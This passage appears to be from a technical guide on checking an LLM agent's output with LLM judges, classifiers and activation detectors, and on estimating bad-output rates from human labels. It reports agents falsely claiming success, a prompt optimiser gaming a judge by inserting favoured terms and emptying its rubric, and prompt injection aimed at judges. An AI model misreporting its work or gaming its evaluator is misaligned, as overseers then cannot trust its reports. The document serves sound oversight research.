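The most surprising result, in the last column, is that giving the judge the list of correct actions and the list of actual tool calls hardly helped, even though it could in principle compare them line by line. Turn-by-turn instructions didn't help either, although they did in Mohammadi's support desk, where the runs were short and the judge had a fixed procedure to compare them with.

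The agents' confident language, which Advani blames for the judges' failure, can explain only part of the problem. Removing the closing message from the prompt raised Claude's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 but left Llama's almost unchanged. The judges also rated honest failures as much more likely to have failed than false successes, but this is a weaker test of the explanation. An agent's admission of failure is strong evidence, so any reader would find those runs easier to judge.

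All five models predate 2026, and the newest did best. Current models might do better, but these results don't show by how much.

### Text classifiers compared with the judges

Advani also trained ordinary text classifiers to separate false successes from true ones. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which ones indicate a false success. On tasks that didn't appear in the training data, three kinds of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On the sample the judges graded, a classifier scored 0.834 and the best judge scored 0.640. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.855.

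This is a large gap, but the classifiers were trained on many labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had only their instructions. The result therefore shows that the transcripts contain useful clues, which an owner with enough labels can exploit, but not that a word counter would beat a judge on a new job where neither has been given examples.

The labelling method may also have helped the classifiers. Every false success had to contain a phrase claiming completion and none admitting failure, a condition that didn't apply to true successes. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the classifier's most useful features. Advani checked for this with two tests. Removing the thirty most useful features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and leaving out the closing message still gave 0.924. The first test used a random split, in which runs of the same task can appear in both training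 and test data. A classifier can then learn which tasks agents usually fail, so the test is weaker evidence for the 0.83 on new tasks.

Much of the advantage disappears in a new domain. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to 0.79, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. The paper agent produces about seven bad summaries a week, so collecting 50 would take around seven weeks and require someone to check about 1,000 summaries.

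In the AppWorld comparison, every run had failed, and the task was to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The scores favour the classifiers even more here, at 0.95 against 0.54 for the best judge, but they don't measure how well either recognises failed runs. A judge that correctly and confidently failed every run would score 0.5. An owner wouldn't need a classifier for this task, because the agent's status field already shows whether it claimed success.

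### The claimed four- to eightfold advantage

Advani also reports that a reviewer who checked only the 10% of runs the classifier rated most suspicious would find 72% of all false successes, compared with 13% using the judge's ratings. From this and similar figures, Advani concludes that classifiers recover four to eight times as many false successes as judges for the same review effort.

The two percentages seem to come from different sets of runs. The share of false successes in a set follows from the reported precision and recall:

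$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the classifier, the implied share of false successes is 10% × 50% / 72%, or about 7%, which matches the full collection of true and false successes. For the judge, it is 10% × 58% / 13%, or about 45%, which is close to the 48% in the sample of about 95 false and 105 true successes. When 48% of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can catch only 21% of them. The judge's 13% was low partly because its set contained so many false successes, so these figures don't establish that the classifier has a fourfold to eightfold advantage.

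The classifier's 72% also fits its AUROC of 0.94 on the random split much better than its 0.83 on new tasks. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of failures, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 still holds. The next table shows what such a gap could mean for an owner who reviews the 14 most suspicious of the paper agent's 140 weekly summaries, when seven of the 140 are bad. It assumes that a check's scores for good and bad summaries form two bell curves of equal width.

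| AUROC | Where this value occurred | Expected bad summaries among the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Guessing | 0.7 |
| 0.64 | Best judge | 1.5 |
| 0.69 | Classifier in a new domain | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | Classifier on new tasks | 3.3 |
| 0.94 | Classifier on a random split | 5.3 |

On this estimate, a classifier would find about twice as many bad outputs as the best judge on familiar kinds of task, and nearly the same number in a new domain. The classifiers were also about 3,300 times faster, taking about a millisecond per run compared with four seconds for a judge. That matters for a service with millions of conversations, but a judge could check a night's twenty summaries in 80 seconds.

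### Detectors that learn only from successful runs

A label-free detector needs no examples of failure. It learns what successful runs look like and flags runs that differ from them. The owner still has to know that the runs it learns from succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests several such detectors on SILENT-Bench, a set of runs on the original τ-bench. The main test has 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and only 64 of them succeeded. In most of the failures the agent simply stopped, often by politely transferring the customer to a human.

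Their main detector uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Just before each step, the detector reads a list $h_t$ of $d = 4{,}096$ such numbers and compares it with their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the steps of successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

If every number is one standard deviation from its mean, $z_t$ is 1. The run's score is its highest $z_t$, so one very unusual step is enough to make the whole run suspicious.

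| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.433 |
| Similarity of the agent's text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of internal activations | 0.787 |

Counting the agent's steps worked better than asking an LLM judge whether the run had failed. The judge called 99% of the runs failures. Because 90% had failed, most of its verdicts were correct, but they were almost no help in identifying the successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore calculated the AUROC from the probability the judge assigned to "failed". This probability was slightly higher on average for the successful runs than for the failed ones.

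This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the test used only one prompt and one model, which had 24 billion parameters and was compressed to save memory. The transcript may also have lacked information the judge needed. Some τ-bench tasks are correctly solved without changing the database, so a success and a failure can end with the same polite transfer. A judge that could query the database would have an easier task.

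The step count separated failed from successful runs moderately well for the airline (0.769) but poorly for the shop (0.585). A paper agent that misreads a table makes the same 22 tool calls as one that reads it correctly, so counting them would not reveal the error.

The activations were also less informative about failures that produced no tool error. In a separate pool of 73 such failures and 62 successes, their AUROC fell to 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), which Naagarajan and Streif describe as the honest headline figure for these failures. They also calculate that if 5% of runs failed, a detector combining activations, text and tool errors would have a precision of 25% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, it would flag about 18 of the paper agent's 140 summaries, four of them correctly.

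Labels added little in this setting. In an earlier set of 165 runs, weights learned from labelled failures raised the combined detector's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.862. That set had only 21 successes, which gave a trained detector little to learn from, so the result doesn't contradict the gains Advani's classifiers made with far more data.

An owner can read a model's activations only by running it on their own hardware or on a server that exposes them. Hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude normally return only text, so many scheduled agents cannot use the best detector in the table. For owners who do have access, the most relevant result may be from FinQA, a set of questions about figures in financial reports, because a wrong answer there resembles misreading the error rates of methods A and B. On 191 questions, the activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 with three models.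 For two of them, its lead over a comparison of the text alone could be due to chance.

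## Why LLM judges make these mistakes

An LLM judge could pass the reversed summary of methods A and B for several reasons. It may not have received the paper, or it may have misread the error rates just as the agent did. It may give fluent wording more weight than content, or its instructions may leave out what matters to the reader. The judge's program may also have failed and returned a default score. These causes need different remedies, and the owner can't tell from a low AUROC which one to try.

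### A judge without the paper

The sentence "Method A outperforms method B" reads the same whether the paper supports or contradicts it. A judge that sees only the summary can notice sentences that are implausible or conflict with each other, but it can't check them against the paper.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect of this gap. They gave the same judge the same text and instructions, both with the source material and without it ("blind"). In one example, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant had replied that its three retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. The blind judge found no error in any of three attempts. With the passages, the judge cited one that gave a range of \$100 to \$300 per square foot.

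Their clearest test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the cheapest did with it.

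Blind judges also flagged many correct statements as wrong. On summaries of news articles, the blind judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. On the labelled claims, providing the document reduced false alarms from 43% to 15%.

Even a 15% false-alarm rate per claim is high when a summary makes several claims. If a good summary contains five claims and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will wrongly flag at least one claim in 56% of such summaries ($1 - 0.85^5$). An owner who checks claim by claim therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate per claim than they would accept per summary.

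Some of the study's other results are less secure. On one dataset, the judge seemed to find 26 percentage points more of the errors when it had the source, but a stricter way of matching its complaints to errors showed no gain. The comparison on labelled claims avoids this matching problem because the judge only states whether each claim is supported. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, recorded their predictions in a private repository before the runs, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set.

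### Which evidence to give the judge

Attaching the whole paper may not be enough. On summaries of long documents, adding the source raised the balanced accuracy that Kumar and colleagues measured only from 0.689 to 0.700, and research papers are long. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, the judge did almost as well with only the three source sentences nearest each claim as with the whole source. Those sentences made up 11% of the source and kept 98% of the recall, with slightly more false alarms. When the judge had the whole source, numbering its sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Nobody has shown that this works equally well on full research papers, where the evidence for one claim may be spread over a table, its caption and a footnote.

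Giving a judge the wrong evidence can be worse than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues attached the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Adding a good reference summary alongside the news article also hurt, lowering balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge tended to flag correct sentences that the reference left out, because a reference summary covers only some of the article.

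This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which a worked solution helped GPT-4 reject wrong answers in maths. The results differ because a maths question usually has one right answer, while an article has many acceptable summaries. Kumar and colleagues also found that a reference helped on factual questions with a single answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference and 0.852 with the source text. The owner of the paper agent can therefore use a list of essential facts to check whether a summary is complete, but should check its other claims against the paper.

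The judge, like the quotation search, needs its own copy of the paper. If it used the agent's partial download, it would be missing the same pages as the agent.

### Mistakes that the judge and the agent share

Giving the judge the paper doesn't help if it misreads the paper the same way the agent did. A model that wrongly treats 12% as better than 9% when writing a summary may make the same mistake when grading one.

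*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

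Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

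When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An owner who upgrades the agent but keeps an old judge could therefore underestimate the improvement.

Shared errors also limit what a second judge can add. Suppose two judges each miss 40% of bad summaries, and the owner reviews every summary that either one flags. If $m$ is the share each judge misses and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

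$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation $r$ | Missed by both judges | Of the paper agent's 7 bad summaries a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 2.0 |
| 1 (same misses) | 40% | 2.8 |

The second judge finds nothing that the first one missed if their errors have a correlation of 1. Independent errors let it find more, but it also adds false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 19 of the 133 good summaries and these errors are independent too, the owner has about 35 good summaries to review instead of 19. The 60% agreement on wrong answers isn't a value for $r$ because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The owner has to estimate $r$ from summaries that a person has also graded.

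The usual remedy is a judge from a different provider. This should help somewhat, but accurate models make similar errors, which limits the benefit. A checker that isn't a general-purpose LLM might share fewer of those errors. Kumar and colleagues tried a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. On answers closely based on their sources, it found as many errors as the LLM judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more freely, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones, so it wouldn't suit the paper agent.

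### Preference for similar models

Owners often choose a judge from another provider because they expect a model to prefer its own writing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, corrected for their accuracy:

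$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the measured rate of agreement, and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is the rate for two models with the same accuracies but independent answers. If two models agree 70% of the time and 50% is expected, $\kappa$ is 0.4.

Nine judges then marked the models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them (average correlation 0.84). Much of this correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate in the multiple-choice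 test (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but their results could also arise without favouritism. Their measure of similarity includes shared wrong answers, and a judge that would have given the same wrong answer may mark it as right regardless of the wording. An experiment to isolate a preference for style would have to keep the content constant and change only which model wrote the text. An owner could have another model reword the summaries before grading, which might remove the effect of a preference for style but wouldn't correct a misreading shared by the agent and the judge.

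### Leniency towards fluent work

Advani suggested that judges miss false successes because they rely on an agent's confident closing language. More broadly, judges may reward text that looks competent.

The evidence that LLM judges are generally lenient is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven LLMs mark short answers to 400 quiz questions, with reference answers supplied. They report that the judges tended to be lenient and had difficulty with answers that were too vague. But the judges that agreed best with people rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, and some judges rejected an answer identical to the reference. The models are old and the task was easy. Still, together with the blind judges' many false alarms, these results suggest that an owner has to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict instead of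 assuming it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. One judge gave a code library 4 out of 5 even though the library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised this error handling as defensive. Telling it to read more carefully might not have helped, because it had found and described the relevant code but treated a serious fault as a strength.

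Wahi tried to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores for 54 code directories. Four successive changes to the grading instructions, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, produced no lasting gain in exact agreement. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before the score instead of after it, since a judge that gives its score first can only justify that score afterwards. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

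The change takes little effort and is worth making, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise amounts to five directories, and the original instructions had matched on 25 of the 54, only three fewer than the final version. Engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. For the paper agent, the judge could first copy the passage that supports or contradicts each claim and give its verdict last.

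### Standards that are unclear or change

A question like "Is this a good summary?" leaves the judge to decide whether a missing sample size matters more than a clumsy sentence. In one of Wahi's contract tests, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause. Another judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked a phrase from the reference explanation.

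Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges apply any stable standard. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs, each in both orders. A consistent judge should pick the same answer in both orders and avoid circles, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A.

When all six answers came from one model and so were close in quality, even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Having a judge first write its own grading criteria for the question reduced reversals by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next, which would explain why written criteria help. People were inconsistent too, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so human labels on close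 cases are an imperfect standard.

A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass both tests, so a consistent judge can still be wrong. The study is also about comparing answers, while the paper agent's judge has only one summary of each paper. The agent's owner can run a similar check by having the judge grade the same summary several times. Verdicts that change between runs often point to a vague instruction or a borderline case.

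One remedy is to replace "good" with specific questions, such as whether the summary states the direction of the main result correctly and whether it gives the number of participants. In an analysis by Kumar and colleagues, telling the judge which types of defect to look for removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer. But a longer list can increase false alarms. In another of their tests, a list of 25 defect types raised recall by 7.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

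Standards can also change while somebody is applying them. Suppose the paper agent's reader grades thirty summaries for accuracy, then finds a medical result based on twelve participants. The reader may decide that every summary should give the sample size, but they didn't apply that rule to the first thirty, and it isn't in the judge's instructions. A fixed rubric can therefore be wrong even if the judge follows it perfectly. The owner should record which version of the criteria each verdict used and regrade some older summaries after a change. Otherwise, the control chart may show a rise in bad summaries only because the reader has become stricter.

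### Faults in the judge's own program

A judge that runs every morning is itself a scheduled LLM program, and it can fail in the same ways as the agent. Wu added a daily LLM observer that criticises the assistant's output from the previous day. It found real declines in quality, including a fabrication, and two bugs in itself. One bug was a file path based on a wrong assumption about the system. The other was a flaw in how it sampled text, which led it to report that a complete text had been cut off. The case shows that such a judge can be useful, but Wu doesn't report how many faults the observer missed or how many of its warnings were wrong, so we can't tell from this case how reliable it is.

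The code that reads the verdict can also fail. In one of Wahi's tests, an agent returned correct findings as a list after a change to its prompt, and the scoring program crashed because it expected a different structure. The evaluation then either halted or reported a pass rate of 0%, depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash. A program that treated every unreadable verdict as a pass would instead let incorrect findings through, which is harder to notice.

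The owner can test a judge with planted faults, just as they can test a deterministic check. Each night, they can send two stored summaries of the same paper, one correct and one with the conclusion reversed, through the same prompt and verdict reader as the real summaries. The program should record a timeout or an unreadable reply as "no verdict", never as a grade.

### When the score is used to improve the agent

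An owner may use the judge's scores to choose between prompts, or let another LLM rewrite the agent's prompt and keep the version that scores highest. The judge's errors then affect the agent's prompt as well as the weekly report, because choosing by score favors prompts whose outputs the judge scores too highly.

Chance alone can make one prompt look better than others that are equally good. If 20 prompts each have a true rate of 5% bad summaries, and a perfect judge grades 140 summaries from each, the average prompt will show 7 bad summaries, but the best-looking one will show only about 2.7. Testing that prompt on new papers would show that it is no better than the rest. But if the judge has a fixed weakness, such as giving higher scores to summaries that contain certain words, a new test won't help, because a prompt that benefits from the weakness will score well again.

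Wahi describes one such case, in which an optimiser, an LLM that rewrites prompts, filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. The exact size of the increase is doubtful because the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. A rate of 23.1% fits 3 cases out of 13, but 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases.

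Wahi's most memorable example involved a judge whose own prompt was being optimised:

1. The judge scored code from 1 to 5, and its scores differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average.
2. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder.
3. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose with none of the expected score fields.
4. The program that read the scores failed to find them and silently entered a 3 for every quality.
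5. The average error fell to 0.92, so the selection program chose the emptied prompt as the winner.

A constant score of 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because it is near the middle of the scale. If the reference scores for three directories are 2, 3 and 4, a constant 3 is wrong by 0.67 points on average, while a generous judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 is wrong by 1.33. The constant score doesn't show which directory is best, but average error doesn't penalise that.

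The fault came from the program around the judge and the choice of measure, not from the judge being fooled, so the case is a better argument against automatic selection by a single number than against LLM judges. Wahi's account of how the problem was found is inconsistent. Wahi describes it as found by a human audit alone, but a later table includes the incident among 13 changes that automatic gates rejected or reversed.

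Wahi proposes making the judge's verdict advisory and letting deterministic checks veto any change, even one the judge approves. Such checks would stop a prompt with no rubric, but not one that adds favoured words in the right format. Wahi also keeps some test cases hidden from the optimiser. On the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi treats this as evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases. If the same judge grades the hidden cases, their scores also can't show whether the optimiser is producing prompts that exploit the judge's preferences. Detecting this requires verdicts from a person or from another check that the optimiser never uses.

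### Letting the agent revise its work

A system can also send the judge's criticisms straight back to the agent and tell it to fix the summary before the reader sees it. Kumar and colleagues tested such a loop on 1,080 responses to instructions such as word limits, for which a program could count how many requirements each response met.

| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards (84% before) |
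|---|---|
| Judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| Correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The blind judge's feedback led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements as failures, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. In a smaller test with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell each round, from 85% at the start to 68%.

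This blind judge was an extreme case, because it had no description of the task. In a follow-up, the judge was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and its feedback still lowered the share by 8 percentage points. Feedback from the informed judge was barely better than a plain instruction to revise. On arithmetic problems, that instruction did the most damage, lowering the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, so revision itself carries a risk.

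The risk is greater when most flags are false alarms. The check in the first section flags 24 of the paper agent's summaries a week, of which only 5 are bad. If the agent rewrote all 24 and fixed half of the bad ones, it would remove 2.5 bad summaries a week. The digest would improve only if the agent spoiled fewer than 2.5 of the 19 good ones, or about 13%. An owner who allows automatic rewriting should keep the originals and compare a sample of both versions with the papers.

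### Judges that look things up

If missing evidence is the main problem, the judge could fetch the evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews judges that carry out checks before reaching a verdict. An ordinary judge grades a fixed package of text, while an agentic judge can choose a check and use the result to decide what to check next. For the summary of methods A and B, it could open the paper, search for "12%", read the table's caption and see that the numbers are error rates. It could also query a database, run code or confirm that a web page exists.

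The survey's own comparison gives only mixed support for agentic judges. It covers five of them and three ordinary judges trained to reason before answering, on benchmarks where the judge mostly picks the better of two answers.

| Benchmark | Best agentic judge | Other four agentic judges | Best ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 73.9% |
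| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which can run code, was the best agentic judge on all three. The systems use different underlying models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. You and colleagues also point out that fixed pairs of answers only partly test whether a judge can find missing evidence. The difference that source documents made for Kumar's judges is a better reason to expect a gain. An agentic judge would get that gain only if it found the right passage, whereas Kumar's judges were given the document.

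A judge that looks things up can also fail in new ways. It may check an unimportant claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread what a tool returns. Like Kaynar's agents, it may turn partial data into a confident answer. A paper or web page might contain instructions to approve the summary, an attack known as prompt injection. Read-only tools limit the damage but don't prevent a false verdict. More checks also take more time and money, and the evidence the judge gathers can make a wrong verdict look well supported.

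Some evidence is unavailable to the judge, whatever tools it has. An archive's search results at 02:00 may be gone by morning unless the agent saved them, so the judge can't always tell whether the agent overlooked a paper or never had the chance to find it. Similarly, the judge can look up the topics the reader has listed, but not a change of interest the reader hasn't told anyone about.

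## Estimating the share of bad output from a judge and a few human labels

The paper agent's 5% rate of bad summaries was assumed for the example. The owner of a real agent has to estimate the rate from human labels, which are a person's verdicts after comparing some of the summaries with the papers. A judge's verdicts can also help, even if the judge is too unreliable to certify any single summary, provided the owner knows how often it errs. The calculations below treat the human labels as correct, although reviewers make mistakes too.

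### What 30 clean summaries prove

Suppose the owner reads 30 randomly chosen summaries and finds no faults. If the true rate of bad summaries is $p$ and faults are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{30}$, which is 21% for a rate of 5% and 4% for a rate of 10%. By the usual convention, the owner rules out only rates that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which are those above 9.5%.

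The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After $n$ clean outputs, the upper limit is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After thirty clean summaries, the rate is probably below about 10%, but it could still be nearly twice that of the agent in the example.

The same formula gives the number of summaries the owner must read to be likely to find at least one bad one. If 5% of summaries are bad, the owner must read 59, or almost three full digests, for a 95% chance, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

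Measuring the rate takes far more reading than finding one fault. The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ estimated from $n$ independent summaries is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 5% of the summaries are bad, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points requires labeling about 73 summaries. Estimating it to within 2 points requires about 460, more than the agent produces in three weeks.

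### Summaries from the same night

These figures assume that faults are independent, but a single broken tool can spoil several summaries on the same night. If the owner reads $n$ summaries, $m$ from each night, and $r$ is the correlation between the quality of two summaries from one night, the sample carries as much information about the agent's long-run rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

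independent summaries. A correlation of 0 means that the summaries are unrelated, and 1 means that each night's summaries are either all good or all bad. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, a full digest of 20 summaries is worth only $20/6.7$, or about 3. The table shows how much the owner gains by spreading the same amount of reading over more nights.

| How the owner chooses 20 summaries | Equivalent independent summaries |
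|---|---|
| All 20 from one night | 3.0 |
| 5 from each of 4 nights | 9.1 |
| 2 from each of 10 nights | 15.4 |
| 1 from each of 20 nights | 20.0 |

Under this assumption, even all 140 summaries from one week would give only about as much information as 21 independent ones, so a good week is weak evidence about the agent's normal performance.

An owner who has verdicts for complete digests can estimate $r$ from how much the number of bad summaries varies from night to night. If faults were independent, that number would have a variance of 0.95. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 6.7 times as large, or about 6.4.

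Clustering matters less if the owner only wants to know how many of last week's 140 summaries were bad. A random sample from the whole week gives an unbiased estimate, however the bad summaries are spread across the nights. If exactly seven of the 140 were bad, reading 48 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is fewer than 59 because each good summary the owner reads raises the share of bad ones among those left.

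### How many summaries a judge flags

Now suppose the owner adds a judge with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In an average week, it flags 60% of the 7 bad summaries and 10% of the 133 good ones:

$$0.60 \times 7 + 0.10 \times 133 = 4.2 + 13.3 = 17.5$$

The judge's precision is 4.2 out of 17.5, or 24%. An owner who counted every flagged summary as bad would estimate that 12.5% of summaries are bad, two and a half times the true rate.

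The number of flags also rises only slightly when the agent gets worse. If the base rate doubles to 10%, the judge flags 8.4 of the 14 bad summaries and 12.6 of the 126 good ones, for a total of 21. That is 3.5 more than before, but the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 3.9 from chance alone. Even an owner who knew the normal average exactly would need eight to ten weeks of flags for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

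Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the size and direction of this error depend on the base rate. For the judge in the example, missed faults and false alarms cancel out when 20% of the summaries are bad. The raw count of flags overstates the share of bad summaries below that rate and understates it above, so it makes a good agent look worse than it is and a poor one look better.

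### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the owner knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, they can work backwards from the flags. The share of summaries the judge flags is

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{recall} \times \theta + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the base rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

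$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

In the example, the formula gives $(12.5\% - 10\%)/(60\% - 10\%) = 5\%$, the true rate. After the true rate doubles, the judge flags 15% of outputs and the formula correctly gives 10%.

The formula is exact for averages, but its estimate for a single week is very noisy. Its denominator is 0.5, so it doubles every chance fluctuation in the flagged share. When the true rate is 5%, one week's estimate has a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. In about 15% of weeks, the judge flags fewer than 14 summaries and the formula gives a negative rate, which the owner can only treat as zero.

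The judge's error rates are a bigger problem, because the owner has to estimate them from human labels too. Suppose the owner reads 60 of the 560 summaries from four weeks and finds 3 bad ones. The judge flagged 2 of those 3 and 7 of the 57 good ones, so its estimated recall is 67% and its estimated false-alarm rate is 12.3%. If the judge flagged 65 of the 500 unread summaries (13%), the formula gives a base rate of 1.3%, although 5% of the summaries the owner read were bad.

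The recall estimate is based on three summaries, so its 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%. When bad summaries are rare, though, errors in the false-alarm rate matter much more. Assuming that the example judge's recall is 70% instead of 60% lowers the corrected rate only from 5% to 4.2%, but assuming that its false-alarm rate is 12% instead of 10% lowers it to 1%. There are nineteen good summaries for every bad one, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many more verdicts than the same error in recall.

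The owner doesn't need to search for bad summaries to label. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that the best set of labels for correcting this judge would contain about 8% bad summaries, not much more than a random sample would.

### Whether the correction is worth its labels

An owner with human labels could also ignore the judge and use the share of the labeled summaries that are bad. For the example judge, this would be much better, because the corrected estimate has about eight times the variance of this simple estimate with the same labels, even if the judge has graded unlimited other summaries.

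Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to be better than one from human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad output, their formula implies that it must be right about 96% of the time when the base rate is 5%. The requirement is easiest to meet near a base rate of 50%, where a simple count of human labels is least certain. They also tested seven judges against this requirement, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

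The correction makes more sense when the owner already has a large set of labels from earlier months. The owner then doesn't have to read any new outputs, and the correction remains valid if the agent's share of bad output changes. But it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same as when the owner collected the labels.

### When the judge's error rates change

A judge's error rates can drift, for example when its provider updates the model or the papers move to a subject it judges poorly. The owner sees only the flagged share, which can rise because the agent got worse or because the judge got stricter. The table shows what happens if the owner keeps using a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

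| What happens | True rate | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| The agent's rate doubles | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| The judge's false-alarm rate rises to 13% | 5% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| The agent's rate doubles and the judge's false-alarm rate falls to 7% | 10% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

A change of three points in the false-alarm rate can imitate a doubling of bad output or hide a real one.

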